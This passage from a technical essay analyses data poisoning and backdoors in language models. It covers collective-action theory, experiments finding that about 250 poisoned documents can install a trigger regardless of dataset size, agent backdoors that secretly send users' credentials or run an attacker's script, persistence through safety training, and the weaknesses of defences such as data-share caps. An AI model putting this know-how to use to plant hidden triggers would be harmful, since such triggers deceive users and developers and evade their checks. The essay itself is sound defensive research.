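
where Δ(x) is the rival's lead at x. If the ordinary records all agree on another label, the group needs more than half of the records about x. If they split 40% to 30% against the target, the lead is 0.1 and a local share of just over 9% is enough. The rest is averaging. The condition is equivalent to 1 − ((1 − s)/s)·Δ(x)·p(x)/q(x) being positive. That expression never exceeds 1, so the fraction of marked inputs where it is positive is at least its average. Averaging p(x)/q(x) over the group's own records gives the total ordinary weight of the marked inputs, which is at most ξ.

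The term for slack is too optimistic. If e is at least s, the ordinary data alone lie within distance e of the training data, so a classifier that behaves as if the group had sent nothing satisfies the definition. That classifier may never give the target label, even where the formula guarantees nearly 100% success. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out a related gap, which is that a distance of e does not by itself justify the threshold e/(1 − e), and 2e is the safe value. The theorem is sound for e = 0, and later versions handle slack differently.

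Members often can't change their labels. A freelancer can edit a résumé but not the platform's judgement of it. In that case, Hardt and colleagues have members add the mark only if their record already carries the target label. The strategy needs every kind of ordinary input to have at least some probability h of the target label, and with e = 0 the guarantee becomes

> success ≥ 1 − ((1 − h)/h) × ξ/s

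With s = 0.1% and a mark that occurs once in 100,000 records, this is 91% for h = 10% but only 1% for h = 1%. Every label in the group's data is true, so a developer who checks the records for wrong answers will find none.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, using 25,000 for training and the rest for testing. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, more than 2,000 times under different conditions to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The mark was a small, otherwise unused dash inserted after every 20 words. To measure success, they inserted the mark into every test résumé.

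When members could change both text and label, the group reliably controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés). When they could change only the text, the model reliably included the target among its predicted skills once about 10% of the résumés in the target class carried the mark. That was between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the class. The text-only strategy did not consistently make the target the *top* prediction.

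The other results fit the theory fairly well. Spacing the dashes 10 or 50 words apart made little difference, as expected if they work because nobody else uses them. When the researchers randomised a small fraction of the training labels, the text-only strategy became much better at controlling the top prediction. Random labels give every kind of résumé some chance of carrying the target label, which raises h. Success was lower when the model trained for fewer passes over the data, so a model that fits its data less closely is harder to influence in this way. These results come from one small model on one task, but they show that the mechanism doesn't depend on the idealised classifier in the proof.

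A group of people is vulnerable to its members' mistakes, unlike a single person with many accounts. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the résumé experiment to groups in which some members insert a different character or put the right one in the wrong places. In the theory, a member who uses a different character adds nothing to the local share at the agreed mark, so the group's effective share falls. Misplaced dashes should matter less, since spacing made little difference in Hardt and colleagues' results.

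### Finite data and several groups

The theorem treats the training data as unlimited, and a group can't calculate the bound because it doesn't know ξ or Δ. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, give a version for finite data that a group can work out from its own members' records before it acts. In their version, the group wins a marked input x if

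> s × (frequency of x in the group's records) > (1 − s) × (rival label's lead at x) + e/(1 − e) + sampling error

Here the lead is the fraction of all ordinary records that pair x with the rival label, minus the fraction that pair x with the target. The group size needed for success therefore depends on the marked input, and a growing group succeeds on these inputs one after another. With a limited number of marked inputs, the curve of success against group size rises in steps. The bounds are also tighter than those of Hardt and colleagues when the data are unlimited.

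They tested this on a simulated platform that rates 1,000,000 vehicles. A group that dislikes SUVs changes its records to describe one type of SUV, leaving only the country of manufacture unchanged, and labels them "Poor". The bound implied that the group needed about 10% of all the records, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. Both figures are far above the 0.5% in the résumé experiment, most likely because these SUVs, unlike a rare mark, already appeared in the ordinary data, where their most common rating was "Excellent".

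The bound can't guarantee success for small groups, even when they would succeed. Its allowance for sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, and part of that allowance covers how often marked inputs appear in ordinary data, which the group has to estimate from its own records. For a platform with a million records, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each estimate misses its allowance, the bound gives no guarantee to a group with less than about 3% of the data, however rare its mark. The kettle contributor has only 0.1%, yet still outnumbers the ordinary records with the same mark by a hundred to one. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality they use is loose for rare events, and suggest sharper ones. They also find that a group with a fixed share of the data can guarantee itself more success on a larger platform, and infer that larger platforms may be more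 exposed. To plant a signal, though, the group needs the estimates only to predict its success, because its strategy doesn't depend on them.

With several groups, a developer might hope that they would get in each other's way. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theorem of Hardt and colleagues to this case. For a classifier without slack, a group with share s succeeds at a rate of at least

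> 1 − ξ·Δ·(1 − T)/s − o·R/s

where T is the combined share of all the groups, R is the combined share of the groups that want a different label, and o is the largest fraction of any other group's records that fall on this group's marked inputs. Suppose 100 unconnected contributors each supply 0.1% of the data, and each has their own mark, which occurs in one ordinary record in 100,000. Their marks don't overlap, so o = 0, and each of them succeeds at least 99.1% of the time. The cap holds for every contributor, and the model has 100 backdoors.

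Rival groups interfere with each other only when they use the same marked inputs. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) analyze groups of equal size with finite data. Groups that plant the same label on the same inputs pool their shares, groups that use separate inputs each rely on their own share, and groups that plant different labels on the same inputs lose their guarantees entirely. They simulated four groups with a combined 40% of 500,000 records, all using the same marked inputs. When the groups were of similar size, the average guaranteed success was 97% if they shared a target and close to zero if they had different targets.

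They also trained real classifiers on data that two groups had edited, with a combined share of 30%. Gradient-boosted trees met the guarantee in all 60 configurations. Logistic regression met it in 58, and the two failures came on data that a linear model fits poorly. In 17 of the 60 configurations, the bound was too weak to guarantee anything. The groups were also far larger than any sensible cap would allow, so the tests support the theory but show little about small contributors.

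Battiloro and colleagues note that adding an association is easier than removing one. A group that adds one can choose a rare or invented input for which there is almost no competing data, while a group that removes one has to outweigh all the ordinary data that support it. A cap on data share therefore makes it harder to change what the model does on common inputs, but does little to stop someone from adding a behaviour where there was none.

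### Could a developer cap the local share instead?

The obvious repair is to limit each contributor's local share to a fraction t of the records about any input. If other people have written n records about an input x, the contributor may keep at most n·t/(1 − t) records about it. With t = 10% and ten records from others, the limit is about 1.1, so the contributor may keep one.

If nobody else has written about x, n is 0 and the contributor may keep no records about it, because even one would be 100% of the records about x and break any limit below 100%. The rule would remove the trigger, but also the only account of a village's history and the first report of a drug's side effect. Much of what makes a large dataset useful is information that only one person has written down.

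The developer also has to decide what counts as writing about the same thing. Few long inputs ever recur word for word, so if x means the exact text, almost everything in the dataset is unique. If x means a topic, a contributor could supply only 1% of the records about kettles but every one that contains their phrase. Checking each phrase is also hard, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens has room for at most 12% of them, so a contributor can easily find an unused one. A developer could look for phrases that only one contributor uses, but this would flag many names and signatures, and a mark need not be a phrase, as with the dash every 20 words in the résumé experiment.

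The alternative is to leave the records in and change how the model responds when there are few of them. In the running example, the developer could count at most one record per contributor on each question and add nine blank records answering "I don't know" to every question. A single contributor then supplies at most one record in ten on any question, even one where nobody else has written, so the shift is at most 10%. This holds for any s and any amount of data.

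The blank records also make the model less likely to give correct answers from honest contributors. If ten different people have written the same correct answer to a question, the model now gives that answer 10 times out of 19 (53%) and says "I don't know" otherwise. To bring the limit down to 1%, the developer would need 99 blank records per question, and the correct answer would appear only 9% of the time. Because training treats ten honest records the same as ten dishonest ones, a learner that ignores small amounts of bad data will also ignore small amounts of good data. The limit also holds only if the model answers in proportion to its records. If it always gives the most likely answer, one extra record can change the answer completely wherever the real records and the blanks are nearly tied.

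A neural network has no separate tally for each question to which a developer could add blanks, but the developer can control how much any record or contributor changes the model during training. The condition that Gauthier and colleagues derive supports this approach, because its left-hand side can never exceed s, so a learner with enough slack need not respond to the group at all. Differentially private training limits the effect of each record without anyone having to decide which inputs the record is about. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies the same signal-planting strategy under this kind of training.

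## How many examples does it take to install a trigger?

Real neural networks usually need more than one poisoned record to learn a trigger. If the number needed grows in proportion to the training data, a developer can keep every contributor below it with a small enough cap on each contributor's share of the data. If the number stays fixed, any such cap will allow a contributor enough records to install the trigger once the dataset is large enough.

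Earlier work on pretraining measured poison as a percentage. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), for instance, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison, and they could not separate the effect of the amount from that of the percentage. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two.

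### Seventy-two models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the datasets ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, which made eight pairings of model and dataset. They tested each pairing with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, and ran each test with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

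The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test passages, once with the trigger appended and once without, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 already means visibly degraded text.

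Charts from Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the three larger models by the end of training. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. With 100 documents, perplexity never rose.

The charts also suggest why 100 documents were too few. As a model sees more poisoned documents, its perplexity after the trigger stays low and then jumps. The jump comes after roughly 100 to 125 documents for the 7-billion and 13-billion models and after roughly 150 to 250 for the 600-million model, so a run with 100 documents ends before it. The smallest model, given 250 documents, began to produce gibberish only about three quarters of the way through training, so 250 was probably not far above its threshold.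 Halving or doubling its clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned documents it needed.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The documents' share of the dataset did not alone decide the outcome, because 100 documents failed at about 0.0028% of the smallest dataset, which had 6 billion tokens, while 250 documents succeeded at about a seventeenth of that share in the largest.

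A cap of 0.1% on a dataset of 260 billion tokens would allow each contributor about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as the backdoor needed. To stop this contributor, the cap would have to be below 0.00016%, and lower still for a larger dataset. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for real attackers is getting a chosen page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed, and that somebody who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make it longer. These runs did not test whether one long page works as well as many short ones.

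Perplexity measures how random the text is, not how often the backdoor fires, so it can't be converted into a shift at triggered inputs. A rise of several hundred means the output changed a great deal on average, but some of the 300 passages may have changed very little.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published saved copies from throughout its training, so the researchers could resume pretraining from the halfway point instead of starting again.

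They trained for 300 more steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much poison each of those batches held. The attack success rates from all the mixtures fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against the number of poisoned sequences seen so far. At a lower poisoned share, the model had seen much more clean data by the time it reached a given point on the curve, but this made little difference.

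The exception was that when poisoned sequences made up a large part of a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them. A contribution scattered across the training data would mostly avoid this.

In another test, they took three copies of the model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of the original run, and trained them on batches containing only poison. All three reached a high success rate after four batches, even though the latest copy had seen four times as much clean data as the earliest. Four batches contain about 4,100 sequences, many more than 250, but this arrangement also concentrates the poison as much as possible.

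### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, in the open chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning data contained harmless instructions, plus equal numbers of harmful requests with refusals and harmful requests with the trigger and an answer. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and took the median of five runs at each setting. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the model complied, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

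They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and found the same pattern, although this model needed more poisoned examples. The success rate for the German backdoor passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. So the number needed is constant only for a given training setup.

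An appendix fits formulas to these results with a program that searches for short expressions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with n examples in total and k of them poisoned, it found

> success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Taking logarithms twice and solving for k gives

> k = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/success rate)] / ln(1/0.9)

The amount of data, n, enters the formula only through the logarithm of a logarithm. For an 80% success rate, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises k by about 17%. The formula is less reliable for the size of k. The printed constants give a k between 32 and 37, below the observed 50 to 90, perhaps because they were rounded. The formula for the Pythia runs does not contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one.

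### A hidden command

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software. The agents carry out ordinary requests correctly, but once the system date reaches 2026, the trigger, they also send the user's credentials to an outside server. Their replies mention only the legitimate work. The contributor here is whoever publishes the model, so no cap applies, but the experiments measure the effects of poisoned and clean data separately.

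They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent sent the credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but the threshold is not sharp. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in the random seed, and their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost the same.

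Pallakonda and colleagues put it too strongly when they conclude that only the count matters because grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with a poisoned share below 15%, in 22 of 48 at 25–35%, in 6 of 17 at 35–45%, and in 21 of 24 above 55%. The success rate rose with the share except for a dip at 35–45%, which is a small group. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with a high count tended to have a high share as well. The runs do show that a high share is not enough when the count is low. The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, which varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, are better evidence that clean data does not dilute a backdoor.

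Clean data did have a clear effect on the agents' behaviour without the trigger. These are the runs in which the backdoor was installed:

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor installed | Of these, fired on at most 2% of untriggered requests | Median firing rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
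| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With little clean data, the agents learned to send the credentials almost regardless of the date. More clean examples taught them when not to, which sharply reduced the average shift, but the shift at triggered inputs stayed above about 90% in all of these runs. Backdoors became mostly confined to the trigger at about the point where clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones. Of the 36 installed backdoors with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 stayed confined, compared with 7 of the other 27. Under any sensible cap, clean examples would far outnumber one contributor's poisoned ones, and the other contributors' clean data would help to hide the backdoor.

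### Harder behaviours and other replications

An outsider who can only post text on the web has a harder time installing a trigger than a model's publisher does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents with clean fine-tuning. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary user's request.

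They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. After all the fine-tuning, the largest model produced the malicious command in a single attempt at rates of 50.9% for prompts with the file-path trigger and 1.8% for those with the rare string. When a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command, the rates were 92.7% and 10.5%. The single-attempt rates are the relevant lower bound because the shift concerns the distribution of a single answer, though an attacker who gets many tries may care more about the 32-attempt rates.

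Success fell steeply with less poison. With the rare string as the trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model trained with 0.1% poison succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each. Models with 0.01% and 0.0005% succeeded on 0.8% and 1.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversed order to noise, since they ran each setting only once. The lowest share is 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, but these documents are much shorter, so the total length is similar, about 500,000 tokens against 420,000. Roughly the amount of text that was enough for gibberish therefore produced the harder behaviour on only about one prompt in 70.

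The number of poisoned documents needed also depends on their form, as well as on the behaviour being installed. Hu and colleagues compared two forms at the same 0.1% share. The weaker form never exceeded 1% on the rare string at any model size, and reached 3.2% on the file paths, compared with 92.7% for the stronger form. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, these experiments cannot show whether the number needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

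Other fine-tuning results from 2026 vary widely:

- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a reliable backdoor from about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.
- In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, gave a success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios. In others the rate stayed below 8% even when the share doubled.

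The number of examples needed to install a trigger in these experiments ranges from about 15 to well over 1,000, depending on the model, the behaviour and the training recipe. Souly and colleagues found that the threshold for one behaviour and one recipe stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows.

### What the same models do without the trigger

The next table compares how the same models or groups of models behave with and without the trigger. The benchmark column compares each poisoned model with one trained the same way without poison.

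| Model and behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger | With a similar phrase | Standard benchmarks, poisoned against clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M–13B, gibberish, 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | Perplexity up by more than 200 | Perplexity stays low | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pythia 6.9B, German (Souly and colleagues) | Success near 100% after poisoning, then falling with clean training | Clean accuracy unchanged | Near-trigger accuracy dips, then recovers to nearly 100% | Within 1 point on all eight |
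| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers, 100 poisoned examples in 1,000 (Souly and colleagues) | 96% success | 100% clean accuracy | 93% near-trigger accuracy | 75% against 50%, 54% against 41%, 69% against 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, sending credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 99.6% success | Fires on 0.3% | Not measured | Average of 18: 45.5 against 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, sending credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 99.7% success | Fires on 0.6% | Not measured | Average of 18: 55.4 against 56.0 |
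| 4B agent, malicious command, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 50.9% per attempt | Fires on 0.0% | Not measured | Average of five: 58.5% against 58.3% |
| 4B agent, malicious command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 1.8% per attempt | Fires on at most 0.06% | Not measured | Same models pooled with the row above |

Benchmark scores barely change in the pretraining rows, as we would expect when poisoned examples make up such a small share of the data. The Pythia benchmark scores come from a model trained on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, so its backdoor had already weakened by the time of the test. Its near-trigger accuracy recovered during the clean training, meaning the model no longer reacts to phrases that merely resemble the trigger, which makes a backdoor harder to notice.

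In the fine-tuning rows, the poisoned Llama model did better than the cleanly fine-tuned one on three tests, and both did worse than the original model, which scored 95%, 84% and 76%. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned data may have helped by adding variety, but an improvement still counts as a shift. On the first test, a set of easy science questions, the two models' accuracy differed by 25 points, which is more than the 10% of the data that was poisoned. The test had only 100 questions, and the comparison is between one pair of models, so run-to-run variation could explain part of the gap.

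The clean and poisoned Qwen models likewise have similar benchmark averages but score very differently on some individual tests. On one programming test, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 and the clean one 11.1. On a test of common sense, the poisoned model scored 56.6 and the clean one 67.3. The poisoned model also trained on twice as many examples, half of them poisoned. Similar benchmark averages are therefore weak evidence that the average shift is small.

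### Fading and safety training

Backdoors weaken when training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data, and the backdoors' success rates slowly declined. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, and the backdoor that faded fastest at first was not the weakest after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell close to zero.

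The timing of poisoned examples can also help the contributor. At a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked very well. Poison at the end had little effect when the learning rate fell steadily to a low value, as it does in many training recipes. Poison scattered evenly through the data, as shuffling would leave it, worked in both cases.

Safety training might remove a backdoor, but results so far conflict. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived it while backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not. In a small test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. The test made the defence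 easier than it would be in practice, because a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on data that included a standard set of safety examples but nothing aimed at the planted command. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, success over 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, and 92.7% at the end. They suggest that the model could not show the behaviour until fine-tuning taught it the format of a conversation. Persistence through safety training has therefore now been tested, but only with poison at 0.1%, which is far more than 250 documents. It is still unknown whether a backdoor from a few hundred documents would survive a realistic version of the same process.

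The evidence on model size is also limited. The largest model these researchers pretrained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo is not public. Hu and colleagues found higher success rates in larger models, rising with the file-path trigger from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect even larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small sizes.

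The counts also don't account for filtering. In the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. A contributor who expected a developer's filters to discard nine in ten of their documents would have to publish about 2,500 for 250 to get through.

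## Why does more ordinary data not dilute a trigger?

When Souly and colleagues added clean data, the number of poisoned examples needed to install a trigger barely rose. The likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. We can see how this works, and when it fails, in a model with one weight reserved for the trigger.

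### One weight for the trigger

Suppose a model chooses between an ordinary answer and a planted one. It computes a score z and gives the planted answer with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

> z = −d + v·t

The variable t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger's weight, v, starts at 0, and d measures how strongly the rest of the input favours the ordinary answer. When d = 4 and the trigger is absent, the model gives the planted answer 1.8% of the time.

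On a poisoned example the loss is −ln P, and its slope with respect to v is −(1 − P)·t. On a clean example the slope is P·t. Clean examples have t = 0, so their slope is zero, and adding more of them does not change v.

With batches of B examples and a learning rate of η, each poisoned example raises v by (η/B)(1 − P). Adding up these small increases gives the number of poisoned examples, k, that it takes to reach a given v:

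> k ≈ (B/η) × (v + e^(v−d) − e^(−d))

The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the size of the dataset, as long as d stays fixed and the model sees each example once. With batches of 10, a learning rate of 1 and d = 4, v has to reach 6.2 for the model to give the planted answer on 90% of triggered inputs. That takes about 152 poisoned examples, whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten billion. With 26 poisoned examples, the model gives that answer on only 17% of triggered inputs, and with 50 it does so on 50%.

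In practice d keeps rising, because clean examples make the trained model more confident in the ordinary answer. In this model, d grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean data. A hundred times as much data adds about 4.6 to d, which raises k from 152 to about 198, or 30%. Souly and colleagues' formula, fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo, implies a rise of 17% for the same increase in data. The two formulas have different shapes, so the similar size may be a coincidence, but in both the count grows far more slowly than the dataset.

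The formula also makes k proportional to B/η, so doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should double the number of poisoned examples needed. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold should cut that number by a factor of sixteen. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments it fell only from 90 to 20, which is the predicted direction but a much weaker effect than the formula implies.

### Examples or training steps?

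In the Pythia experiments, putting more poisoned examples in each poisoned batch raised the total number needed to plant the trigger, though it took slightly fewer training steps. Souly and colleagues therefore suspect that the number of successive steps on poisoned data matters. The one-weight model instead predicts that the total would stay the same, since ten poisoned examples in one batch push v ten times as far as one.

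One possible reason is that developers usually train large language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If only poisoned batches affect a weight, a batch with one poisoned example moves it about as far as a batch with five hundred. Under pure Adam scaling, the outcome would depend on the number of poisoned batches, whereas under plain gradient descent it would depend on the number of poisoned examples. The observed result lies between the two. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave it to future work.

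In a huge, shuffled corpus, few batches contain more than one poisoned document, so the number of batches with a poisoned document is nearly the same as the number of poisoned documents. Neither number depends on how many clean batches come in between.

### A penalty on weights brings the share back

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. Suppose the developer adds (λ/2)·v² to the average loss and trains until the loss stops falling. At that point the pull of the poisoned examples on v exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

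> s × (1 − P) = λ × v

The share s appears because the loss is an average. Each example counts for 1/n of it, where n is the size of the dataset, so k poisoned examples pull with a combined strength of k/n. The penalty doesn't shrink as n grows. With d = 4 again, a success rate of 90% requires s = 62λ. If λ is one in a million, the numbers are:

| Training examples | Poisoned examples needed: one pass, no penalty | Poisoned examples needed: penalty, trained to the minimum |
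|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 152 | 62 |
| 20 million | 152 | 1,240 |
| 100 million | 152 | 6,200 |

Both columns use the same model and poisoned examples and differ only in training, so whether the count stays constant depends on the training procedure. If the developer reduces λ in proportion to 1/n, the balance depends only on k and the count is constant again. If there is no penalty and training never stops, v keeps growing, and even one poisoned example is eventually enough.

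A single pass with a penalty lies in between. The penalty shrinks v by a fraction ηλ at every step, which adds up to about ηλn/B over a pass, or n divided by ten million with the numbers above. In datasets much smaller than ten million examples, the penalty has almost no effect. In much larger ones, v fades between one poisoned example and the next, so the share of poisoned examples determines the result.

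A developer could therefore restore dilution with a strong enough penalty, but the penalty, like the blank records, would also weaken the model's recall of facts that only a few honest documents mention.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats training in more detail, using a linear approximation around a saved copy of the model, with Adam as the optimiser. It derives that the poison's influence grows as a power of training time. If the influence is proportional to s × (training time)^p, where s is the poisoned share of the data, and the model sees each of n examples once, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given influence is proportional to n^(1−p). That number is constant only if p = 1, as in the early stage of the one-weight model. Larger datasets need more poison if p is below 1 and less if p is above 1.

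### When clean data does reach the trigger

A real network has no weight reserved for one phrase, so clean examples change weights that the trigger also uses and can have some effect on it. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, whereas in the unpenalised one-weight model it would not fall at all.

Clean data that comes before the poison can also matter. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end. Fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end when they followed 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to where the planted behaviour is harder to learn. A larger d would have this effect in the one-weight model, but only a small one.

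*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) collects cases in which clean data had a much stronger effect. In one, Rando and Tramèr poisoned preference data, which records the answer a person preferred out of two, and found that fractions below about 5% did not produce a backdoor that worked on every request. Another concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Replacing 25% of the data with outputs from a model without the trait almost eliminated the effect. The second case fits the gradient accounting because no trigger separates the two kinds of data and the clean examples push on the same weights as the others.

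In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean examples strengthened the trigger's effect. A model trained only on poisoned examples hardly learned the trait, but with clean examples added, it learned to show the trait when the trigger was present. The one-weight model explains part of this. If every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data distinguishes the trigger from the rest of the input, and clean examples supply that contrast. But the one-weight model doesn't explain why the poisoned examples had so little effect on their own, because it predicts that after training on them, the trait would appear with or without the trigger.

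### Room for a backdoor

The trigger's weight could grow because the clean task didn't use it. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a general condition in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider a two-label classifier that fits all of its training data, including the poisoned examples. The attacker adds a trigger to inputs with one label and changes their label to the other.

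They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a class of models can label in any way at all, while still giving the right label to ordinary inputs with probability 1. It measures how much a model can learn on top of its task. They prove two results about the sets that an attacker can make by stamping triggers on inputs:

- If the capacity is at least 1, a backdoor exists. The number of poisoned examples that guarantees it depends on the success rate the attacker wants and on how flexible the class of models is, but not on the number of clean examples.
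- If the capacity is 0, no backdoor can meet their definition of success.

Suppose a linear classifier's inputs have 1,000 features, but ordinary inputs vary in only 50 directions. The capacity is then at least 950, since the weights in the other directions don't affect the classifier's output on ordinary inputs. An attacker can shift inputs in one of those directions and teach the classifier to respond to that shift. With enough spare directions, one chosen at random will usually work, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the ordinary data look like. A capacity of 950 also leaves room for 950 different backdoors at once.

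If the ordinary inputs fill a solid region in all directions and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin, any tilt of the boundary changes the label of some ordinary inputs, so the capacity is 0. Capacity depends on both the data and the model, so a more flexible class of classifiers can have spare capacity even when ordinary inputs fill the whole space. In Manoj and Blum's example, a classifier on the line from 0 to 1 may switch its label at most 10 times, and the true label switches only twice. The remaining eight switches leave room for at least four planted exceptions, because each takes one switch in and one out.

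The theorem only partly supports the constant count of poisoned examples. The number it guarantees to be enough grows with the model's flexibility, which would suggest that larger models need more. Larger models did not need more in the pretraining experiments, so the guarantee is probably loose for networks. The theorem also assumes that the model fits every training example, which is closer to training without a penalty until the loss reaches its minimum than to making one pass through a corpus.

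Manoj and Blum also show how a limit on the weights can remove the spare capacity. Suppose every clean example needs a score of at least 1 on its correct side, and the weights are only as large as the clean task requires. A trigger that moves an input by no more than the distance between the clean data and the boundary can then change the score by at most 1. A poisoned example needs a change of at least 2, from +1 on one side to −1 on the other. No allowed classifier can therefore fit both the clean and the poisoned data, and the developer can see from the remaining training error that something is wrong.

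Manoj and Blum suggest a related check for developers who know what kinds of trigger are possible. The developer trains the model to give the right label under every possible trigger. The result is either a model that resists them all or a training loss that stays high. On handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. For language models, the set of possible triggers is hard to write down. Manoj and Blum also cite work suggesting that a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on new ones, so removing its spare capacity could hurt its performance.

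### How strong does the trigger have to be?

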